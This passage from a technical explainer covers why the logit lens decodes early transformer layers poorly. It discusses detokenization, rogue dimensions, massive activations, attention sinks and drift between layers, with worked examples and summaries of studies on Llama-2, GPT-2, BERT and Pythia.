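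Real multi-token words need a different check because they have no row in W_E for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues replaced X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with the hidden state of a word's last token. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B reproduced the full word in 64% of cases. The model can evidently use many of these states as input embeddings, which again suggests that they have an input-like form. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked, so either the model never forms a single representation of those words or this method can't extract it.

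#### Information about the pieces fades

Feucht and colleagues tested their probes on the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia. In early layers, accuracy on both the preceding tokens and the last token itself dropped sharply. The same happened at the last token of named subjects in factual prompts. After "Star Wars", for example, a probe may no longer be able to recover "Star" or even "Wars" from the state at "Wars". Accuracy declined more slowly at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call the sharp drop token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model forming a single representation of the word or name.

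"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because the probes were trained on all kinds of tokens and would also fail if word-final states kept the same information in unusual directions. Feucht and colleagues checked that the tested sequences were no rarer in the training data than other sequences, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

Erasure is also a weak test for any particular word. Feucht and colleagues used it to search Wikipedia text for token sequences that the model treats as single units. Of the sequences they found, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities for Llama-2-7B, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8B. In both models, the search found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text.

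### What newer work changes

The studies from 2022 to 2024 established the general order of events but mostly relied on correlations. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested attention and the MLP separately by moving each one's output from one run of the model to another. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they split single-token words into pieces. Near the end of the model, they then measured how similar the last piece's state was to the unsplit word's state.

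Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" (similarity 0.91) but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful run's word. Across 6,409 pairs, copying at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap on average.

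They also compared words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these words, copying the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The attention effect was about eight times smaller in a control with ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so early attention does not do this to the same extent everywhere.

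Busigin and Pinter dispute the idea that the MLP looks up stored words, because similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they gradually increased the layer 1 MLP output from zero to its normal size. This is weak evidence against a lookup, since adding half of a single retrieved vector to the stream would also move the state part of the way. The smooth change also fits the "soft" lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues had described, which combines several vectors.

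Busigin and Pinter's results also revise how early detokenization happens. In Llama-2-7B, the state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap for two-piece words, and the state after layer 6 was enough for six-piece words. Their experiment tested whether an early state contains enough for the remaining layers to reconstruct the word. Kaplan and colleagues found a peak at layer 15 in the same model, but they were testing whether the word's row in W_E is already the closest match.

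The experiments suggest that the information can be present more than ten layers before decoding with W_E recovers it most reliably. The exact delay is uncertain because Busigin and Pinter used selected pairs without surrounding text, while Kaplan and colleagues used random splits in context. But a delay is plausible because the early signal is faint. The vectors written by the three most important attention heads had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding. Random vectors of the same size (4,096 coordinates) typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the signal is real but far too weak to guarantee that the right word ranks first.

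The number of layers needed varies with how a model encodes position. Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models. Those with rotary position encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into attention, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap. Those that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. BLOOM-7B1, which uses a third method, fell in between. Size, depth and training data didn't separate the two groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary models can find the previous token in a single step, but they haven't tested this.

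All of these figures come from words that the tokenizer would normally keep as a single token. Rare words and names that it always splits have no single-token version to compare with, so it is still unclear whether models handle them the same way.

### How much of the failure this explains

When the lens outputs the input token in an early layer of a tied model, a ready explanation is that the state still encodes that token and resembles its embedding. Retained token identity also readily explains noise in the first few layers of an untied model, provided that W_E or a probe still recovers the token.

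Detokenization can also make a readout look worse as the hidden state comes to represent a word better. The logit lens can return only tokens in the vocabulary, and "northeastern" is not a single token in Llama-2-7B. Even a perfect representation of that word would therefore decode to fragments, related words or noise. The model may have to convert such representations back into tokens before giving its answer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found late-layer neurons that seem to do this, including one that responds to "st" and promotes "rag" as the next piece of "straggler".

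However, many unreadable layers come after detokenization should have finished. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that even the Jacobian lens gives noisy, mostly uninterpretable readouts in roughly the first third of the model. None of the rotary models needed more than five layers, which would be less than a sixth of a 32-layer model. The input-token readouts that Belrose and colleagues found in BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M also last longer than joining word pieces should take, persisting through more than half the layers.

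Lad and colleagues divide processing into four stages: detokenization, building features from context, turning those features into predictions, and sharpening the final distribution. During the second stage, which runs to about the middle of the model, other studies find that probes for properties such as place and time improve quickly. Over the same layers, the logit lens output gets only slightly closer to the model's final output. On this view, the logit lens cannot read the middle layers because they represent the context and not yet a prediction of the next token.

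The logit lens may fail at early layers because they still encode the input token and don't yet contain a prediction of the next one. But the evidence that the prediction is missing comes from the lens, which would also miss a prediction it couldn't decode. A better check is to use a probe trained to predict the next token, like those of Feucht and colleagues. If the probe is much more accurate than the lens at layer 8, the layer contains usable information that the lens misses, and the retained input token cannot be the whole explanation.

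Comparing the readout at common single-token words and at the last pieces of split words in the same text can show how much detokenization contributes, because only split words have pieces to join. If the readout at layer 8 fails only at the last pieces, detokenization is a likely cause. If it fails equally at both, and the current token also ranks poorly under W_E and a probe, something else must be the cause.

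## How to check whether a few large dimensions control the readout

A layer can hold readable content and still give a useless readout if a few coordinates are so large that they outweigh the others. These large values come in two kinds. A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance over many tokens is far larger than that of the others, so it can distort the readout at every position. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a fixed coordinate at only a few tokens, often the first one, so it directly affects the readout only at those tokens.

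### How one coordinate can decide the scores

Suppose that a model uses RMSNorm with a gain of one, and that its states have four coordinates. Token A has the unembedding row (1, −1, 1, 0) and token B has (0, 0, 0, 1). The state h = (1, −1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged:

score of A = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3

score of B = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1

If the last coordinate rises to 40, the root mean square becomes about 20 and the normalized state is roughly (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, 2.0):

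score of A = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.15

score of B = 0 + 0 + 0 + 2.0 = 2.0

Token B now scores highest, even though the first three coordinates still match A perfectly. Changing their signs would not change the top token, because together they can move A's score by only 0.15 in either direction.

Under RMSNorm, the ranking changes because the large coordinate adds so much to B's score. Without the division, the scores would be 3 and 40, so B would still score higher. The division affects the probabilities by shrinking the other three coordinates twentyfold, so two tokens that differ only in those coordinates get nearly equal scores.

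The learned gain and the unembedding weights can weaken or strengthen the effect on the ranking. Coordinate k adds

γ_k w_(v,k) h_k / RMS(h)

to the score of token v, where w_(v,k) is the token's unembedding weight for that coordinate. With a gain of 0.025 on the last coordinate, B's score in the example falls to 0.05 and A wins again. But A's lead is only 0.1, which gives it a probability of about 52%. The gain cannot undo the shrinking because the model applies it after the division. A gain of 2 would instead raise B's score to 4.0. The unembedding weights matter in the same way. If every token has the same weight for a coordinate, its size doesn't affect the ranking, but if the weights differ widely, a large value favours the same tokens every time.

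A large coordinate can produce either the same few tokens at every position or a nearly uniform distribution. LayerNorm can also cause the repeated tokens, because it adds a learned offset β after dividing by the standard deviation. If one large coordinate makes this division shrink all the others but has little effect on the scores itself, the fixed term W_U β can determine the ranking regardless of the text.

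### Rogue dimensions

Early work on rogue dimensions looked mainly at encoders such as BERT, which fill in masked words and normalize the state at the end of every layer. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for these dimensions in the weights of that normalization. They flagged a coordinate if both its gain and its offset lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, they flagged coordinates 308 and 381. Coordinate 308 had large values in most layers, and 381 stood out in layers 7 to 10. Up to 95% of the tokens in their sample had abnormally large values in the flagged coordinates.

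This search does not carry over directly to most current decoders, which don't normalize the stream itself between layers. It is better to measure the states, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did in *All Bark and No Bite*. They took random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split the cosine similarity of their states, u and v, into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_k u_k v_k / (|u| |v|)

If a few coordinates contribute most of the average similarity, they dominate the comparison. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, for example, coordinate 667 had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates had a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

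The results for the 12-layer GPT-2 are more useful for the logit lens. At layer 0, the three largest terms made up only 16% of the average similarity. Their share rose to 64% at layer 1 and stayed between 64% and 81% up to layer 11. GPT-2 therefore has rogue dimensions in nearly all its layers, but not in its embeddings.

The average similarity at layer 0 was already 0.48. No small set of coordinates accounts for this, so the embeddings must share a direction spread over many coordinates. The smallest GPT-Neo model also has a large mean embedding, which a search for large coordinates could miss.

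### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for extreme single values. They count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (here meaning the states of all tokens at one layer). Their results for three models were:

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens affected | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude |
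|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters and some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

In Llama-2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In the 13B model, they appear at layer 4. The largest Llama-2 model has values above 15,000. GPT-2 also has massive activations, but only at the first token.

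These values are large enough to overwhelm a readout. A single value of 2,622 among Llama-2-7B's 4,096 coordinates raises the root mean square to at least 41. Normalization divides by the root mean square, which reduces a coordinate at the median of 0.2 to 0.005 or less and the massive one to nearly 64. Sun and colleagues found that the normalized states of two such tokens, "Who" and a newline, were extremely similar. They examined the normalization before attention, but the final normalization performs the same division, so the lens may return much the same list for any first word.

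Massive activations and rogue dimensions can occur at different coordinates. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, using an older definition that requires large values at many tokens and layers. None of these features shared a coordinate with the massive activations.

The distinction is less clear in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values of rogue dimensions often depend on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the input. In layers 2 to 11, the average cosine similarity between the states of two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A coordinate can therefore be moderately large for most tokens and enormous for the first.

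### How massive activations arise

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge within one early layer rather than gradually, and links this to the layer's normalization and weights. Knowing where they emerge helps when checking whether they coincide with a failed readout.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified a trigger for massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model random five-token sequences so that meaning could play no part. In one sequence, the first token's input to the second layer's feed-forward network had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and magnitudes below 2 in all other coordinates. The network turned this fairly modest input into massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model.

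To test whether coordinate 894 was responsible, they fed the network random vectors after moving the largest value in each to a chosen coordinate. Massive activations appeared when that value was at coordinate 894, but not at 0 or 1742. Mao and colleagues found a similar trigger in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The size of the jump comes from the way these networks multiply two signals:

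FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero. If one input coordinate has a large value x, the SiLU gate and the up-projection it multiplies both grow in proportion to x wherever the gate is open, so their product grows with x². Doubling x then roughly quadruples the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all of this growth goes through one column of W_down, which has only a few large entries.

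*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) similarly describes early feed-forward networks as quadratic amplifiers for tokens that align with a particular direction. The details are still disputed. Mao and colleagues criticise a related explanation that assumes SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged for these tokens, because this was approximately true in only one of their six models.

Massive activations are also closely tied to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention without carrying relevant content. The attention weights at each position must sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, normalization turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical vectors. Attention heads can then learn to find these vectors in any text and use them as sinks.

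The reason training produces this arrangement is less certain. Sun and colleagues argue that it gives attention a constant bias. They trained a small GPT-2 in which each head had an extra learned key and value to attend to. The massive activations disappeared and the model performed equally well. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) instead emphasises that attention sinks also concentrate gradients during training, and that massive activations may help to regulate those gradients. The two explanations are compatible, and the test below doesn't depend on which is right.

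### Testing the effect on the lens

The test changes the states that go into the lens but leaves the model's own computation alone:

1. Save the states at every layer for a few thousand positions from many separate texts, keeping the first position of each text apart.
2. At each layer, list the coordinates with the largest means and variances over the other positions. Then list any massive activations and the tokens where they occur.
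3. In a copy of each state, replace the suspect coordinates with their means at that layer, and apply the final normalization and W_U to the copy.
4. Compare the new readouts with the old ones, using the rank of the model's final top token, the KL divergence and the number of distinct top tokens.
5. Repeat the replacement with the same number of randomly chosen coordinates.

If the final token's rank improves much more than in the random control, variation in the suspect coordinates was hiding usable content. If the readout becomes more varied and the final token still ranks poorly, those coordinates caused the repetition but aren't the only problem.

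#### Finding the suspects

The first position needs to be checked separately because it can make an ordinary coordinate look rogue. Suppose that a coordinate is 3,000 at the first token of each 128-token text and zero everywhere else. Its mean over all positions is about 23 and its standard deviation is about 264. Full stops, newlines and common words can cause the same problem in models such as Mixtral. Adding a beginning-of-sequence marker does not solve it. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations persisted in all three models in the table, although some of Mixtral's moved to the marker.

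A three-standard-deviation threshold is too loose by itself. If the means of 4,096 coordinates followed a normal distribution, about 11 would cross it by chance. Kovaleva and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the same coordinate to stand out in both sets of weights and in many layers.

A coordinate's share of the state's squared length is a more direct measure of its effect on normalization:

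s_k = h_k² / |h|²

Averaging this share over tokens also keeps a few extreme positions from dominating the result, because each token's share is at most 100%. Under RMSNorm, coordinate k shrinks all the other normalized values to √(1 − s_k) times what they would be if it were set to zero. A share of 50% leaves them at 71% of that size, and a share of 99% leaves them at 10%. A coordinate therefore flattens the readout only when its share is very high.

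Very large values can also cause numerical errors. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that values in Gemma-3 can exceed float16's maximum of about 65,500 and produce infinities. Squaring any value of 256 or more in float16 also overflows, so it is safer to run the lens's normalization in float32.

#### Choosing the replacement value

Belrose and colleagues recommend replacing the value along a direction with its mean because later computation may rely on a constant there. Setting the value to zero would remove that constant and create a state unlike any the network normally handles.

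However, mean replacement can miss a large coordinate's influence because it removes the coordinate's variation but not its average size. If the last coordinate in the opening example were 40 at every token, the replacement would change nothing. Massive activations cause the same problem. The largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of only 141, so replacing it with its own mean barely changes the state.

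If the readout doesn't change, the test is worth repeating with different reference values. For a rogue dimension, we can use its mean at the final layer, because training fitted the gain and W_U to states from that layer. Early states are often much shorter than final ones, so we should scale this mean by the ratio of their typical lengths, measured without the suspect coordinates. For a massive activation, we can use the coordinate's mean at ordinary positions in the same layer. If this makes the first token's readout depend on the actual word, the massive activation was hiding information about that word.

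The method also works for a direction spread over many coordinates. For a unit vector u and a mean state h̄, the replacement is

h′ = h + [u · (h̄ − h)] u

This replacement changes only the state's component along u. If u points along the mean state, the replacement keeps the average offset, so a final-layer reference is again better for testing whether a shared vector causes the failure.

#### Calculating each coordinate's contribution

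We can also find out what decides the ranking without replacing anything. Under RMSNorm, coordinate k contributes

γ_k (w_(a,k) − w_(b,k)) h_k / RMS(h)

to the lead of token a over token b. In the opening example with the last coordinate at 40, that coordinate contributes about 2.0 to B's lead over A, and the other three together contribute −0.15. If the suspect coordinates contribute little to the lead of the unrelated top token over the model's final choice, they aren't responsible for the wrong ranking. They may still be flattening the probabilities.

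This calculation can also catch problems caused by modifying a lens. For example, keeping only the largest entries of a Jacobian lens can leave mostly outlier coordinates and produce filler tokens.

### Why removing the coordinates from the model is a different experiment

Changing a state before decoding it affects only the readout, but changing it while the model is running affects every later layer, including how much other positions attend to that token. For example, when Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero at layer 2, where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, became infinite. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no such effect.

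Setting massive activations to zero damages the model, but when Sun and colleagues set them to their average values, accuracy and perplexity hardly changed. The model depends on their nearly constant values, not on their small variations from one text to another, so the damage doesn't show that they carry information about the text. The lens skips the later attention layers that rely on those constants, so a coordinate can be essential to the model and still contribute only noise to the readout.

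Removing rogue dimensions can also seriously damage a model. When Kovaleva and colleagues set the normalization weights for all the outlier coordinates to zero in every layer, the loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53 in BERT-base and from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Removing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. Disabling the BERT-base outliers in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model, so most of the damage came from changes accumulating across layers.

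Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing from GPT-2's last layer the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the model's predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling six coordinates throughout a larger GPT-2 increased perplexity more than 300-fold. The studies chose coordinates differently, and only the second let the damage spread through the whole model, which helps to explain the apparent conflict.

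The last-layer result also shows that a very large coordinate can have little influence on the scores. However, Timkey and van Schijndel removed coordinates by setting their LayerNorm gain and offset to zero. At a final normalization, this removes a coordinate's own contribution to the scores, but its value still affects the mean and variance used to normalize the other coordinates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much the coordinate shrinks the others.

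### Comparing the layers where large values and failures appear

If a few large coordinates cause decoding to fail, the failure should begin in the layers and at the positions where they appear. It should lessen when they shrink, or when the hidden state becomes more like the states the output stage was trained on. This can be checked by plotting those coordinates' share of the state's squared length beside the decoded rank of the token the model finally predicts.

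In GPT-2, the presence of rogue dimensions does not explain why later layers are easier to decode. The rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel measured persist from layer 1 to layer 11, yet the logit lens's guesses improve steadily over a similar range of relative depth. The two results come from GPT-2 models of different sizes, but the lens can evidently work while rogue dimensions are present. The gain and unembedding weights may suppress those coordinates, or training may have adapted the output stage to their usual values.

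A coordinate that is large in early layers but not in the final one is more suspicious, because the output stage was trained only on final-layer states. Massive activations fit this description, since they usually fade in the last few layers. In Llama-2-7B, they can explain a constant readout at the first token between layers 2 and 30, but not failures at layers 0 and 1, where these activations have not yet appeared. They have no direct effect on ordinary tokens at any layer.

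Readouts at ordinary positions also seem to become coherent before the massive activations fade. *The Latin Substrate* found coherent readouts in the last ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the closely related Llama-3-8B, and in the models they tracked layer by layer, these generally lasted until the last few layers. These results come from different models, so it would be better to measure readout coherence and massive activations in the same one.

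Massive activations can affect other positions indirectly, through attention sinks. Sun and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every later position. If that vector raises the scores of particular tokens, the lens could return those tokens throughout the text. In Llama-2-7B, this repetition would begin at layer 3, just after the massive activations appear. Replacing individual coordinates at ordinary positions could miss this effect, but replacing the whole shared direction with its final-layer value should reduce it.

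For most models, the evidence that large coordinates cause early failures is still circumstantial. Belrose and colleagues suggest only that the logit lens's predictions could look worse than the state's content warrants if the lens relies on the presence or absence of particular rogue dimensions. The replacement test can settle the question for a given model. If the readout is still noise after both kinds of replacement, the cause may be a broader shift between layers, like the one that remained in Pythia 12B after Belrose and colleagues removed its two outlier dimensions.

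## How to measure the shift between early and final representations

If an early readout is still noise after the replacement tests, the next explanation to check is usually representational drift, meaning that early states are arranged differently from the final states that the unembedding matrix W_U was trained to decode. Drift can mean that the average state moves from layer to layer, that the direction encoding a particular feature rotates, or that the information lies in directions that barely affect W_U's output. Correcting one of these problems can leave the others in place, so it helps to measure them separately.

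### A small example of each problem

In a two-dimensional example without normalization, the unembedding rows for tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The final-layer state is (1, 0) when the model predicts A and (0, 1) when it predicts B, so the predicted token scores 1 and the other scores 0.

Suppose that an early layer's states contain the same predictions plus an offset of (0, 3):

state for A = (1, 3): score of A = 1, score of B = 3

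state for B = (0, 4): score of A = 0, score of B = 4

The lens returns B both times. The two states still differ exactly as they did before, and subtracting the offset repairs both readouts.

Now suppose that there is no offset, but the early layer stores A as (0, 1) and B as (1, 0). The lens returns B for A and A for B. If the states were five times as long, the wrong token would get a probability of over 99%, so even a confident readout can be wrong. No offset can fix both states, because fixing A's requires raising A's score relative to B's by more than 1, and fixing B's requires lowering it by more than 1. Only a change of basis, here swapping the coordinates back, fixes both.

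Finally, add a third coordinate that W_U almost ignores, so that A = (1, 0, 0.01) and B = (0, 1, −0.01). The early layer stores its prediction only there, as 5 for A and −5 for B, while the second coordinate holds an unrelated 0.2. The state for A is (0, 0.2, 5):

score of A = 0.05

score of B = 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15

The lens returns B, although the sign of the third coordinate identifies the right token perfectly. Multiplying that coordinate by 100 repairs the readout.

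| Problem | Measurement | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The average state has moved | Compare the layers' mean states | A constant offset |
| A feature's direction has turned | Compare that direction across layers | A change of basis |
| W_U barely reads the information | Project states onto the singular vectors of W_U | Amplifying the weakly read directions |

A trained affine map can make all three repairs at once, so its success doesn't tell us which one the layer needed.

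### The average state and the growth of its length

Subtracting an early layer's mean state, μ_l, from the final layer's, μ_L, gives the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out. Adding this difference to every early-layer state before decoding restores that average without any training, whereas the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues has to learn its offset.

The simple version has a weakness, because states tend to get longer with depth. Suppose that the states at layer 5 vary by about 5 units around their mean, and that the final mean has a length of 60. After the correction, each state is about 60 units long, and only 5 of those depend on the text, so the readout becomes nearly the same everywhere. It is safer to rescale the deviations as well:

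h′ = μ_L + s (h − μ_l)

Here s is the typical distance of final states from their mean, divided by the typical distance of layer-l states from theirs. Both means should leave out the first position and any other tokens with massive activations. The formula shifts and scales the states but doesn't rotate them. If it makes a noisy layer's decoded output readable, the change in the mean between layers was the main problem.

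In GPT-2, the average length of a state grows roughly exponentially with depth, and the last layer's states are much longer than the rest. Part of the reason for such growth is geometric. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found that each layer's update is nearly at a right angle to the state it joins. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths then add up:

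|h + F|² ≈ |h|² + |F|²

If each of 32 updates were 30% as long as the current state, the final state would be about four times as long as the first. Lombardo and colleagues report that the updates also get longer throughout the model, accelerating sharply near the end, by up to a factor of ten.

Normalization keeps this growth from affecting the plain lens, but the growth still affects the comparisons that people use as evidence of drift. In the example with 32 updates, the first state remains in the sum unchanged, yet its cosine similarity with the final state falls to about 0.25 because the later updates outweigh it. Low similarity between distant layers therefore does not by itself show that any feature's direction has changed.

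### Covariance similarity in Pythia 12B

The most direct evidence that the arrangement of states changes with depth comes from Belrose and colleagues. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix C_l, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. They compared layers with the Frobenius cosine similarity:

sim(C_l, C_k) = ⟨C_l, C_k⟩ / (|C_l| |C_k|)

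One measure compares the covariance matrices of the early and final states by treating each matrix as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine between the two lists. Dividing by the matrices' norms controls for the growing length of the states. A covariance matrix doesn't include the mean, so the measure can't detect a shift in the average state.

Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the comparison. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and a thousand others have a variance of 1. Any two layers that share the large coordinate will have a similarity above 0.999, regardless of the other coordinates. A layer with a variance of 1 in every coordinate will have a similarity of only about 0.03 with either of them. The raw comparison would therefore show one abrupt change where the outlier appears and almost nothing else.

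When Belrose and colleagues removed the two dimensions, they found that the covariances of two states gradually become less similar as the number of layers between them grows. They also note that the covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from those at the layers before it, and suggest that this could make the logit lens misinterpret earlier states. That may be part of the problem, but in many models the readouts just before the last layer are already good, so a sharp change in covariance evidently doesn't always spoil a readout.

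Covariance similarity can also miss a shift, because it shows which directions vary at each layer but not what those directions encode. In the example where A and B trade places, the set of states is the same before and after, so the covariances are identical and the similarity is exactly 1, even though every readout is wrong. The similarity can also fall when no existing direction has turned, because a layer that adds new, unrelated features changes the covariance.

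#### Moving a translator to another layer

Belrose and colleagues ran a second test that depends on decoding. They applied each layer's tuned-lens translator to states from the other layers. The transfer penalty is the resulting increase in prediction error (cross-entropy loss):

penalty(l → k) = loss of translator l on layer k − loss of translator l on layer l

In Pythia 12B, the penalties were generally low, especially between nearby layers. Neighbouring layers therefore encode predictions similarly enough for one translator to work on both. Translators transferred better between layers with more similar covariances (Spearman's ρ = −0.78 between penalty and covariance similarity).

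This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since both quantities depend on how far apart the layers are. Nearby layers would have similar covariances and low penalties even if the two quantities had no other connection. Comparing only pairs of layers the same distance apart would be a stricter test.

The penalties are also asymmetric. They are higher when a translator trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions (layer 5 and later, according to Belrose and colleagues) is tested on states from a layer without them than in the reverse case. The translator may learn to rely on the outliers as a constant and fail when they are missing. But the asymmetry could also come from how the penalty is defined. Moving a translator from layer 20 to layer 2 would raise its loss even without outliers, because layer 2 contains less information about the next token. Subtracting the loss of layer 2's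 own translator would remove that effect.

#### Following one feature

Neither measurement follows a single feature through the model, which is what the claim about turning directions requires. A simple way to do this is to choose a property that stays fixed throughout a text, such as whether it is in English or French. At each layer, subtract the mean state of the French texts from that of the English ones:

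d_l = mean(h_l, English) − mean(h_l, French)

The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between the directions d_l and d_k for every pair of layers. Comparing estimates from two halves of the texts at the same layer shows how high the similarity could be. If the similarity between layers 3 and 30 is near zero, but a probe can separate the languages at every layer in between, the direction has turned or the model has rewritten the feature elsewhere. If the similarity stays high, something else must explain why the lens fails on that feature.

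### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

A singular value decomposition shows how strongly W_U responds to each direction. It finds a set of perpendicular unit directions v_i in the residual stream, each with a singular value σ_i that gives the length of the resulting list of scores. For a state x,

|W_U x|² = Σ_i σ_i² (v_i · x)²

A component of length 10 along a direction with a singular value of 0.1 contributes as much to this total as a component of length 1 along a direction with a singular value of 1. Before the decomposition, we should fold the normalization gain into W_U and subtract the average row from every row. Otherwise a direction that raises all the scores equally would get a large singular value, although it has no effect on the probabilities.

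In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined these values in three Llama-2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one value is far larger than the others, which stay roughly level until they drop at the very end. The other two models look similar. Most directions therefore have comparable gain, and a small group has much less. The direction with the largest value closely tracks token frequency, so a stray component along it could fill a readout with common tokens, or with rare ones if its sign were reversed.

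#### What the low-gain directions are for

Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" (256 of 5,120 in the 13B model). Experiments on 405 English prompts suggested that the model uses these directions for an attention sink, although the initial idea was that a model might keep long-range information there without disturbing the next-token scores. At the first token, the feed-forward network in layer 3 writes a very long vector that is almost entirely dark. This vector serves as the sink and stays until the last few layers. Its timing closely matches that of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in the same model.

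To test whether the dark directions matter at tokens other than the first, Cancedda swapped parts of each state with the same parts of a state from another text, at the same position and layer. This left the first token unchanged because its state is the same in every text. When Cancedda instead deleted those parts at every token, the model's loss fell abruptly once the dark directions were kept. Deleting parts of only the first token's state also produced an abrupt drop, but swapping did not. Cancedda concludes that the dark directions mainly support attention sinks. This is evidence against Llama-2 storing a large amount of predictive information in them, though they could still hold a small amount.

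There is less evidence for the layers where the logit lens works worst. Cancedda compared the length of each state's dark part with the length of the rest, and the average ratio over all tokens stayed below 0.75. For a random vector it would be about 0.23. A ratio of 0.75 would mean that 36% of the squared length lies in 5% of the directions, so states below this limit could still have a lot of dark content. More importantly, the measurement leaves out layers 0 to 3, because the attention sink has not formed there yet. The best hint about early layers is that the 13B model's first feed-forward network can write strongly into the dark directions, based on its weights.

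A direction with a low singular value can still influence token scores. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, calculated the state that would give each token a score equal to the logarithm of its frequency. They then removed one singular direction at a time and recorded how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. In versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral, the scores changed most when they removed the directions with the largest or smallest singular values.

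Part of this result follows from how the state was calculated. To produce a given score through a direction with a gain of 0.01, the state needs a component 100 times as large as it would with a gain of 1, which cancels out the low gain. The experiment shows that weakly read directions can help separate frequent tokens from others, but not that real early-layer states have large enough components in those directions to change a readout.

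#### Whether early information is orthogonal to the unembedding

People often explain unreadable early layers by saying that the information in them is orthogonal to W_U. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), for example, suggests that a state at layer 2 may hold positional information orthogonal to W_U. It gives no measurement to support this, and Cancedda's ratio doesn't cover that layer.

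It is more plausible that some directions affect the logits only weakly than that they are orthogonal to W_U. A direction orthogonal to W_U must be orthogonal to every token's row, which means its singular value is exactly zero. W_U usually has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so every direction can change the logits at least slightly.

In GPT-2, we can easily measure how strongly the unembedding matrix W_U acts on positional information. For each position vector p, we divide the length of W_U p by the length of p, then compare this ratio with the ratios for random vectors. Models with rotary position encoding add no position vector to the residual stream, so the layers would have to write any positional information found there.

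*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* measures alignment, but only for item counts. In Qwen3-8B, linear probes recovered the number of items in a passage almost perfectly from every layer tested (R² of 0.977 at layer 0 and at least 0.99 at the others). Yet the directions that encoded the counts had absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.032 with the unembedding rows for the digits. Even when its answer was restricted to the nine digits, the model gave the right one only 13.7% of the time. Retraining just those nine rows raised accuracy to 60.7%.

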